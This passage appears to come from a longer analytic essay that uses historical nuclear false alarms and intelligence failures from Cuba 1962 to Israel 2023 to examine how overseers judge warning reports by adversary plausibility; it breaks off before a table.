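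At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off before the alarm ended, though the president was not on board. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown assured Carter that they had not, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

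### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm may be about a different alarm. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, heard it from Brzezinski and retells it in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no launches had appeared on the other warning systems.

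The Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Several details favour June. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, and Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference that night. The figure of 2,200 also resembles the numbers on the screens in June, when a fault was turning zeros into twos. But 250 does not fit that pattern, and Gates was repeating someone else's memory, so the date remains uncertain.

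On either date, the scare ended because other warning systems did not report an attack. Gates says Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and asked Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Nothing in Gates's account suggests that Brzezinski asked whether a Soviet attack made sense.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD used to test its lines to the other command posts by sending them constant messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 a faulty chip, worth 46 cents, put twos in place of some of the zeros. It did so at random, so different posts received different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence on 3 June:

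| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200; no other post shows any |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen begins to show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 |
| Soon afterwards | The display shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
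| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

A display at SAC had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers changed a computer program so that it would recognise the error. When the fault returned on 6 June, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the backup centre's showed 2,020. The program did not recognise the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

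Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the posts were receiving significantly different numbers, and the display did not follow any logical pattern or sequence they would expect from a missile launch.

The officers could check the report against the silent sensors, and its conflicting numbers made it internally inconsistent. The missing pattern comes closest to a strategic plausibility check, because the officers compared the report with a prediction of what a real attack would look like. But much of that prediction could come from physics, since satellites should see a launch first and radars should pick up the missiles minutes later, whatever the Soviet Union hoped to achieve. The officers also didn't need a theory of Soviet strategy to doubt that 220 missiles had already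 landed.

NORAD could not easily notice the problem because its own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers, and it had no display of what it was sending to the others. SAC's staff discovered the disagreement by telephoning NORAD. Afterwards, engineers added a display of outgoing messages at NORAD and removed the missile count from the test message. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first.

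Human approval limited the response but didn't prevent every precaution. SAC started its bombers' engines even on data it knew was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, since senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before sending the bombers to attack. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also sets off precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

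Both investigations raised the possibility of a missed attack. Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion while the officers, who had already decided that the data were wrong, searched for the cause. They asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it. An overseer who has just identified a fault could easily blame it for whatever appears next, including a real attack.

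### The Soviet satellites, September 1983

The alarm of 26 September 1983 is the best evidence that someone has used a strategic plausibility check under pressure. The Soviet Union had accepted its early-warning satellites into service only nine months earlier. That night a computer program reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it reported several more, which was enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, reported that the alarm was false.

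Podvig, relying on Petrov's own account, reports that Petrov had three reasons: an American attack without warning was unlikely, even in a tense period; a real attack would not consist of a few missiles; and the system was new, of questionable reliability, and known to produce false alarms. The first two are facts about what a rational opponent would do, and the third is a fact about the detector. An overseer needs both kinds, as the odds calculation showed.

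Petrov also had evidence from that night. His crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the operators could also see the picture from the satellites' sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. This was an internal consistency check rather than a sensor cross-check, because the picture and the computer's warning came from the same satellites. A later commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. It had classified sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

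Petrov's reasons all supported the same conclusion, so nobody can tell how much the plausibility check contributed. If the picture had seemed to show five rising missiles, he would have had to weigh his view of American strategy against two apparent confirmations of an attack.

Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. The alarm appears to have gone automatically up the chain of command to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. Alarms reached that level fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat this one as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov, although his report helped.

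Soviet procedure put several steps between an alarm and a launch, even if the alarm was believed. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leadership could send a "preliminary command" that made an order possible, but the General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, usually the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners were willing to wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. The human approval test therefore did not depend on anyone reading the alarm correctly.

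Podvig's argument also has limits. Almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so historians rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the record were full. The military leadership also took this alarm seriously enough to appoint a high-level commission, which suggests that it was worse than the usual malfunction. The procedure may have changed, too. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything has exploded, although Podvig suspects that the basic operations remain the same.

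In Podvig's account, plausibility reasoning played a broader role than the story of one officer suggests. Soviet personnel expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which helped them dismiss alarms that came without either. They also thought their equipment was unreliable. Together, these beliefs protected the Soviet Union from false alarms, but they would have made a real surprise attack harder to believe.

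### Soviet training data and a mistaken order

The Soviet Union had a false alarm similar to NORAD's test-data error. On 13 January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. According to the Podvig account, the computer simulated missiles from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, another system mistook an American missile track that the Soviet military used for calibration for a real attack. Neither error set off the procedure for retaliation.

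In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one, a division-level centre, obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure.

This was purely a case of humans approving an action, since there was no claim about the United States to check. They probably reasoned in a similar way, because an order to prepare for war makes little sense when nothing has led up to war. But if the order had been genuine, the same behaviour would have left nearly all the units unready. Podvig does not explain how the centres recognised the error, so it is unclear whether they had a good way to tell a false order from a true one or just tended not to believe such orders.

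### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the system apparently generated an alarm. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders and authorising the preliminary command.

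According to Podvig, Yeltsin probably had not used his terminal. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Even if the leaders conferred, no account describes them issuing the preliminary command. So the popular story that Russian nuclear forces spent about eight minutes on high alert is doubtful.

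The radar had correctly detected a large rocket launch. A second sensor would have confirmed it, and the report would have contained no contradiction. A plausibility check could have raised doubts about a lone rocket flying north from Norway, but an adversary may deliberately choose a small attack. The operators lacked an innocent explanation. Norway had announced the launch in advance, and Podvig thinks the alarm most likely occurred because the notice never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site, so experience would not have helped them.

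Nobody has established who in Moscow concluded that the rocket was harmless, or why, so the incident should not count as a success for any of the four tests. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards, which made it less likely that operators would have to guess.

### What the record cannot measure

Every known alarm of a nuclear attack has been false. An officer who answered "false alarm" every time, without looking at the screen, would have a perfect record. So would an officer who reasoned carefully and would catch nine real attacks in ten, and so would one who could give excellent reasons but would catch none. We therefore can't tell from sixty-odd years of correct decisions which of these kinds of officer made them.

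The record gives only a rough upper limit on how often officers would mistake a false alarm for an attack. In the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater counted, American officers evaluated 147 possible threats and never called a missile attack conference. If every evaluation had the same independent chance of reaching the president by mistake, that chance would be below about 2%, with 95% confidence. At 98 evaluations a year, a 2% chance would still mean about two such mistakes a year. The record gives no upper limit on the share of real attacks that officers would dismiss, because there have been no real attacks to count.

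The known alarms are also an incomplete sample. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could say only that they might happen two or three times a year. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were almost unknown for many years. It also cites Bruce Blair's finding that American warning systems kept failing after 1980, but without setting off alerts.

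Most of the well-documented alarms came when no war seemed close, which made them easier to doubt. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the Archive summarises, argues that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the American alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officials who ask what a rational adversary would do may find an attack implausible on a quiet night but plausible during a confrontation, even if the same computer fault caused the alarm. Satellite data showing no launches is equally informative in both situations.

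When the tests agreed, it is hard to tell which one stopped the false alarm, so the cases where they conflicted are more revealing. In November 1979, the display showed what looked like a strategically plausible Soviet attack, but the sensors detected nothing, and the officers believed the sensors. There is no well-documented case in which independent sensors confirmed a mass attack and an officer rejected it because the opponent had no reason to launch one. In that situation, a strategic plausibility check would be the only reason to reject the warning, and a mistaken check would do the most harm.

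Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. The 1979 error was an accidental exercise in which NORAD's staff briefly had to treat a simulated attack as possibly real. To measure how often officers would miss a real attack, an exercise would also have to show false launches on the satellite and radar displays without the officers knowing it was an exercise. Doing this on a live warning system would risk starting a nuclear war.

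## When has reasoning about a rational adversary gone wrong?

Intelligence analysts have judged several real attacks, whereas no nuclear warning officer has ever had to judge one. In 1962, 1973, 2022 and 2023, governments or their intelligence services discounted the signs of a hostile move largely because it seemed to make no sense for the opponent, who then made it. In 2003, similar reasoning led American analysts to the opposite error. They could not see why a ruler without banned weapons would obstruct inspectors, so they wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had them.

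### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its military shipments to Cuba. American intelligence agencies had to judge whether it would also send missiles that could strike the United States. Their joint estimate of 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), called this unlikely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

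Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board that drafted the estimate, describes how the analysts reached their judgment in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The CIA's inspector general later searched more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have given analysts pause, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs taken that month showed no missile sites and repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

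Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from Soviet aims. They believed that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba to deter an American invasion and protect Fidel Castro's government. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and they presumably knew how strongly Americans felt about a communist Cuba. Long-range missiles might provoke the invasion that Soviet leaders wanted to prevent. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a cable from the day before the estimate, summarises the analysts' conclusion that the risk of American intervention made missiles unlikely unless Soviet policy had changed radically. They saw no indication that it had.

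The analysts correctly saw that Soviet leaders wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, notes that Khrushchev did fear an invasion, but calculated that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. The analysts had expected this fear to keep missiles out of Cuba, but it gave him a reason to send them. Kent concedes that the analysts never considered whether Soviet leaders might think long-range missiles would deter an invasion better.

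One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the nuclear missiles, and he told a White House group so on 10 August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send advanced anti-aircraft missiles to Cuba unless it had something important to protect there. This was also an argument about what a rational adversary would do, and its conclusion was correct.

Kent did not think the wrong answer showed bad work. He argued that analysts can usually predict a foreign leader who is sane, has to discuss decisions with advisers, understands the country's traditional interests and is well informed. They will probably miss a leader who suddenly does something that looks suicidal and leaves no hard evidence beforehand. The analysts had failed, he wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Some critics told him that the analysts should have put themselves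 in the Soviet leaders' place. He replied that analysts already knew this as the first rule of their trade.

Smith thinks the analysts knew the rule but did not follow it. They had imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone questioned whether Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. If someone had, the analysts could have stated the assumption in the estimate, and Washington might have told the Soviet government how angry it was. Smith also points to a "paradox of expertise", in which specialists who know a country's habits well are slow to recognise a radical change.

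### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, during the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass near the ceasefire lines, but it still rated war unlikely the day before the attack.

Israel's intelligence analysts relied on a theory that Israelis came to call "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, because without them the Israeli air force would destroy the Egyptian army, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so the analysts inferred that neither country would attack.

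Israeli analysts based the Concept on secret information from Egypt, not on a projection of their own thinking. Some of the information came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and for a time the Concept described Egyptian thinking well. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land within range of Egypt's own anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to restart diplomacy. Egypt could do this without defeating the Israeli air force. The analysts assumed that Egypt would fight only if it could win a conventional military victory, and they did not notice when their information went out of date.

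Egyptian exercises made the mistake easier. Egypt's army had trained along the canal many times, and during 1973 it repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. That spring, Israel's leaders feared war and put their forces on higher alert, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged an attack unlikely. When none came, Zeira's reputation grew. Egypt then announced another exercise for the start of October, and the analysts could explain the troops and bridging equipment by the canal as part of it. By Bayes' rule, each build-up that ended peacefully had made the next one weaker evidence of war.

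The analysts had a different explanation for Syria's build-up. Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so Syria might be preparing for another Israeli strike. Either explanation was believable by itself, but the analysts needed both to be true in the same week, whereas a joint attack would have accounted for both build-ups.

Some of the evidence was also hard to explain as part of an exercise. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. A junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had written that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the warning on. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed the intelligence directorate's stubborn attachment to the Concept and recommended removing Zeira.

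### Iraq, 2003

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons, probably had stocks of chemical weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. They were wrong on all three. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, investigated and described the analysts' reasoning in detail in its *Case Study*.

The analysts believed that Saddam wanted to dominate the region. His conventional army had decayed, so they thought he would need weapons of mass destruction to intimidate Iran and Israel. He had used chemical weapons before, and had hidden a large nuclear programme from American intelligence until 1991. He had also obstructed United Nations inspectors for years and stopped cooperating altogether in 1998, so the analysts inferred that he had something to hide.

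Saddam had ordered his stockpiles destroyed in 1991, after inspections turned out to be more intrusive than he expected. He told only a handful of people, and Iraq failed to document what it had destroyed. He wanted to escape economic sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to keep believing he was dangerous. A thorough inspection would have exposed his weakness, so he had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even though he had no weapons for them to find.

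The likelihood ratio depends on how often a ruler without weapons would also obstruct inspectors. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a ruler with weapons would obstruct them, and a 30% chance that a ruler without weapons would. Obstruction then triples the odds that the weapons exist. If the chance for a ruler without weapons is actually 80%, because such a ruler wants to frighten a neighbour, obstruction raises the odds by only an eighth. The analysts had good evidence of obstruction, but it was much weaker evidence of weapons than they thought.

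They also failed to let opposite evidence count against the existence of weapons. With the first set of figures, full cooperation would be seven times as likely from a ruler without weapons, so it should cut the odds that Iraq had them sevenfold. Iraq did at times become more open, but a 2006 CIA review quoted in *Time* found that its "clumsy but genuine" moves towards transparency had seemed to confirm its skill at concealment. Analysts treated some high-strength aluminium tubes in the same way. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and their dimensions exactly matched those of tubes in rockets it had declared in 1996. Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium and dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

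Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports matched what they already believed.

The commission blamed analysts for never considering that Saddam might have disarmed, though it did not expect them to work out that he had. Over twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether he might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. Yet they had long known that sanctions threatened his rule. An estimate from December 1993 called sanctions his "Achilles' heel" but assumed that he would not fully comply with UN resolutions. One human source had said that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to regard reports that contradicted the accepted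 view as disinformation.

It is debatable whether this was mirror-imaging. The 2006 CIA review, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, acknowledges that analysts concentrated on the weapons that mattered to Americans and thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect. But the WMD Commission points out that other Arab governments also believed Iraq had the weapons, as did Saddam's own generals, who were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that it did not. So people who shared much of Saddam's background misread him too.

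### Ukraine, 2022

From November 2021, the United States and Britain warned that Russia might launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. France, Germany and the Ukrainian government doubted it almost until the invasion began on 24 February 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the *Guardian* for a February 2026 investigation that the Americans had shared overwhelming evidence, but their allies were convinced an invasion "simply made no sense".

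Everyone could see tens of thousands of Russian troops near the border. The Americans and British had also intercepted military messages about actions that would have been pointless without an invasion, and had seen signs that pro-Russian groups inside Ukraine were preparing for one. By January they knew that Russia had plans to land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelenskiy. Until late, they lacked solid evidence that President Vladimir Putin had decided to carry out the plans. French and German intelligence thought the build-up was a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine. A British defence intelligence official recalled that the sceptics began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

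The sceptics had serious military reasons. Russia's force of more than 100,000 troops was large for a threat but small for occupying Ukraine. Russia reportedly expected only a tenth of Ukrainians to resist, but that would still have been four million people. Polish intelligence had a good view of the troops in Belarus who would have to march on Kyiv. Its head, Piotr Krawczyk, remembered them as mostly new recruits, short of fuel, ammunition and training, who looked more like a distraction from a smaller attack in the east. According to *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion* (*The Moscow Times*, 2025), a group of Ukrainian military experts argued a month before the invasion that an attempt to capture most of the country had "no chance of success".

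The sceptics were largely right that an invasion would fail, and the attack on Kyiv did fail. But they concluded from this that Putin would not try it, which follows only if Putin also expected failure. Krawczyk said his service had assumed that Russia's intelligence agencies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his soldiers. In fact, a tiny circle had planned the war without serious criticism from experts on Ukraine.

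American and British intelligence agencies wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within weeks, partly because they relied on Russia's inflated estimates of its own forces. Putin believed much the same thing, so their error made his decision easier for them to understand. The Europeans judged the battlefield more accurately and found his decision harder to understand. The American error also hurt Ukraine. When its defence minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, the Pentagon turned him down, and he concluded that the Americans thought his country was doomed.

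The memory of Iraq also made allies cautious. One European foreign minister told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that he had believed the United States in 2003. The Americans often hid the sources of their most sensitive intelligence, so the allies had to take it on trust. The allies could reasonably give less weight to unsourced claims from agencies that had been badly wrong before. But the troops were visible on commercial satellite images, and the earlier error did not make an innocent explanation for them any more likely.

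Zelenskiy had further reasons for doubt. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that this was what Putin wanted. His chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, thought Russia would stick to deniable, small-scale aggression. Yermak spoke often with Dmitry Kozak, Putin's chief negotiator on Ukraine, but Kozak himself did not learn of the invasion plan until days before the attack. Russia had also massed troops at the border in spring 2021 and then announced the end of its exercises, so recent experience suggested a bluff.

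Outside experts made similar forecasts. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed English-language predictions from late 2021 onwards and found that most called a full invasion improbable because it would do Russia so much damage. The forecasters were right about the damage and about Russia having access to information that pointed to it. They underestimated how much risk the Russian leadership had become willing to take and how badly it processed that information. For example, Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments promptly froze them. Driedger and Polianskii, who had also thought an invasion unlikely, add that the evidence for both factors was weak before the invasion.

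*Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 senior officials from NATO headquarters and five member states about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many officials had assumed that Putin shared their preferences. French officials had expected him to use economic pressure and subversion, which looked like ways to control Ukraine with smaller losses. A French diplomat said the invasion really was a strategic mistake for Russia, but that the French had erred in thinking "our rationality was exactly the same as Putin's". Washington threatened sanctions that would cost Russia a tenth of its economy. Western officials expected such losses to weigh heavily with Putin, and gave too little weight to how much he wanted Ukraine. The paper does not blame the method of weighing costs and benefits, since a model can allow for an opponent who likes risk or underestimates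 costs.

### Israel, 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border at dozens of points and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had obtained a version of the attack plan more than a year earlier. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that the roughly forty-page document, which Israeli officials called Jericho Wall, described a barrage of rockets, drones that would disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot.

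Israeli officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely followed the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but thought the scenario was imaginary.

In February 2025, the Israeli military published the main findings of its inquiries into the October 2023 attack. Its intelligence officers had believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than fighting Israel, and that heavy losses in 2021 had deterred it. The worst attack planners expected was a raid through about eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than sixty routes. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reported the following month that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated either as a threat to prepare for.

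Each belief made it easier to dismiss evidence against the other. If Hamas could not carry out the plan, then the plan was a fantasy that revealed little about what Hamas wanted, and if Hamas wanted calm, nobody needed to worry much about what it could do. Armed groups write plans that they never use, so the document alone was limited evidence that Hamas would attack. A rehearsal that matched the plan was much stronger evidence, because a group with no intention of attacking has less reason to spend a day practising.

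The officers also mistook quiet on the border for a sign that deterrence was working. The military later concluded that Hamas had come close to launching the attack on three earlier occasions. An opponent who is waiting for a better moment can look the same as one who has given up. The officers made this mistake even though Israeli military intelligence had set up a unit after 1973 to challenge its own assessments.

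### What was wrong with the adversary models

Each model contained a mistake that an analyst could in principle have looked for.

| Fault | Clearest case | What the analysts assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aims | Israel, 2023 | Hamas wanted above all to keep governing Gaza | Its leaders would risk their rule to attack Israel |
| Wrong beliefs | Cuba, 1962 | Khrushchev expected missiles to provoke the United States | He expected working missiles to deter it |
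| Missing option | Iraq, 2003 | A ruler with no weapons would prove it | He could disarm and keep bluffing |
| Out-of-date information | Israel, 1973 | Egypt was waiting for long-range aircraft | Sadat had stopped waiting a year earlier |
| Mirror-imaging | Ukraine, 2022 | Putin would weigh economic losses as Western leaders would | He cared more about controlling Ukraine |
| Opponent's blunder | Ukraine, 2022 | Putin would see that his force was too small | He expected little resistance |

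Most of the cases involve more than one of these errors. For example, the Egyptian plan for a limited war was also an option that analysts missed, and in the Cuban estimate, analysts assumed Khrushchev would judge American anger as Americans did. Mirror-imaging can lead analysts to attribute the wrong aims or beliefs to an adversary, but it was not the main problem in 1973, when the analysts had relied on information from inside Egypt. Telling them to "think like an Egyptian" would have led them back to the Concept, because Egyptian leaders really had thought that way.

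An action can be predictable even if it turns out to be a blunder. CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* argues that Putin took a rational gamble and lost, and that calling the invasion a mistake does not help analysts avoid the next surprise. Driedger and Polianskii put more weight on bad information and false confidence. On either view, an analyst who knew what Putin expected could have seen why he would attack. Whether an action would work is evidence of whether the opponent expects it to work, but it is strong evidence only if the opponent gets honest advice.

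It is hard to establish whether the leader of a secretive government is well advised, but outsiders can often see that the government is secretive. By 2021 Putin was so isolated that when the director of the CIA travelled to Moscow to see him, they spoke only by telephone. Before 2003, American agencies had themselves described Saddam as an impulsive man who ruled through fear and decided everything with a few relatives. These were reasons to doubt that either man would act as a well-advised leader would.

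### Can a reasonable estimate be wrong?

Kent was right that a single bad outcome does not prove an estimate unreasonable. If analysts correctly give each of twenty possible attacks a 5% chance, on average one of them will happen. It is fairer to judge an estimate by what the analysts could have known and whether they used it.

The Cuban estimate does fairly well on this test. The analysts had little direct evidence, and they explicitly asked whether the Soviet Union would send missiles. But Kent himself says a leader has to be well informed before analysts can predict him from his interests. Kent admits he did not know who in Moscow read the Soviet ambassador's reports, or whether Khrushchev trusted them as much as stolen documents. So the analysts were confident that Khrushchev understood the American mood, but they did not know how he learned about it. They could have noticed that gap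 in September 1962, without hindsight.

Kent's appeal to Khrushchev's "mistake" is less convincing. An estimator can explain away almost any failed prediction by saying that the opponent should have known better. The size of the mistake is also unclear. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The estimate had said the Soviet Union wanted to protect Castro's government, and that government survived. Kent took some comfort in knowing that Americans had reacted as angrily as his analysts expected, but the estimate depended on how Khrushchev expected them to react.

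Kent also defended committing to one answer. He warned that an estimator who lists every terrible thing an opponent might do will either bore policymakers into ignoring a real danger or frighten them into a bad decision. This is a sensible objection to treating the worst case as a forecast, but the estimate could still have explained what its forecast depended on. It could have called missiles unlikely and added that they would become much more likely if Moscow thought it could install them before the United States reacted. Smith notes that since the mid-1990s senior policymakers have increasingly asked for alternatives of this kind, including unlikely ones with serious consequences.

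The other four failures are harder to excuse. In 1973 the analysts had more signs of war than their theory could easily explain, and in 2023 analysts had the plan and a report of a rehearsal. The sceptics of 2022 had detailed warnings from two allies, although they could not check all of them. The direct evidence on Iraq was poor, as it had been on Cuba, but the Iraq analysts never wrote down the possibility that turned out to be true. Kent's defence works best for analysts who considered the right answer and had little evidence for it.

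### Why famous failures give no error rate

Historians and commissions study these cases because something went badly wrong. When analysts correctly dismiss a false report of an attack, nothing happens and few people hear of it. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* makes this point about Iraq. The weapons estimate was one of only three classified assessments of Iraq that the agencies produced jointly in that period. Two investigative reports of about 500 pages each criticized it, while accurate assessments of what would follow Saddam's fall received little attention.

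Suppose analysts receive 1,000 reports of an impending attack, of which 10 are true. They apply a plausibility check and dismiss 980 of the false reports and 4 of the true ones. Historians will write about the 4, and judged by those cases alone the check always fails, even though only about 0.4% of all 984 dismissals were wrong. But the check also missed 40% of the real attacks, which may be the figure that matters most to a government that cares mainly about surprise attacks.

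Nobody has the full set of reports needed to calculate either rate for the real cases. Kent claimed that his office, which produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, had been right in "hundreds of cases". But he was defending the office and gave no tally, and many of those estimates may have been easy.

Correct dismissals also helped to cause some of the failures. Zeira was right to dismiss the threat of war in the spring of 1973, as was anyone who doubted in April 2021 that Russia would launch a full invasion. Being right made people more confident in their view of the opponent, months before that view failed. A count of past successes would have included those judgments, so it would have made the check look most reliable just before the attack.

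## Do intelligence analysts' methods improve the judgment?

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence analysts to use *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures for testing a judgment. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). Three of the techniques could support a strategic plausibility check: Red Team Analysis, the Key Assumptions Check and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Experiments on ACH have found little sign that it makes people more accurate. Controlled tests of the other two are hard to find, although there is some evidence on whether taking an opponent's role helps predict its decisions.

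### How analysts use the three methods

For Red Team Analysis, the CIA's primer recommends a team that knows the opponent's culture and way of working and is separate from the analysts who wrote the original assessment. Members imagine themselves in the opponent's position, ask what would worry them and whose advice they would trust, and then write policy papers as the opponent's officials might. In the invasion example, they could draft a memo to the neighbour's president comparing an invasion, a blockade and another month of negotiations.

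A red team could improve the adversary model, especially if the overseer has been assuming that the adversary thinks as the overseer does. *RT Handbook v6*, a US Army guide, recommends a red team when an assessment contains strong judgments about an adversary's behaviour, to correct for "too much of a rational actor approach". The team's answer would be more informative if the team had to choose among all the opponent's options without knowing which one the AI system had reported.

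MacDonald, who writes about analytic methods, describes the Key Assumptions Check in four steps. The analyst states a conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, considers what would make each of these assumptions false, and removes any that the conclusion does not need.

Suppose an overseer doubts the invasion report because the neighbour has called up no reserves. The overseer is assuming that an invasion would require reserves and that a call-up would be visible. The overseer is also assuming, without stating it, that the president knows how many troops the invasion needs, as European governments wrongly assumed about Putin in 2022. Writing these assumptions down shows the overseer where to look for more evidence. It also helps the overseer estimate the chance that the adversary model is wrong, which limits how far the model can discredit an alarm.

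ACH is the most elaborate of the three. Analysts list the possible hypotheses and the significant evidence, then build a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. One row at a time, they rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). They remove evidence that does not help distinguish the hypotheses, add up the negative ratings in each column, and rank the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero as most likely. Before reporting the result, they check whether it depends on a few critical items. They also list signs to watch for.

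Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would add rival explanations to a plausibility check. An overseer who asks only whether an invasion makes sense may find it far-fetched and not notice that an exercise or a bluff would explain the evidence even less well.

### Why only contradictions count

Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence. Applied to the invasion report, their ratings might look like this:

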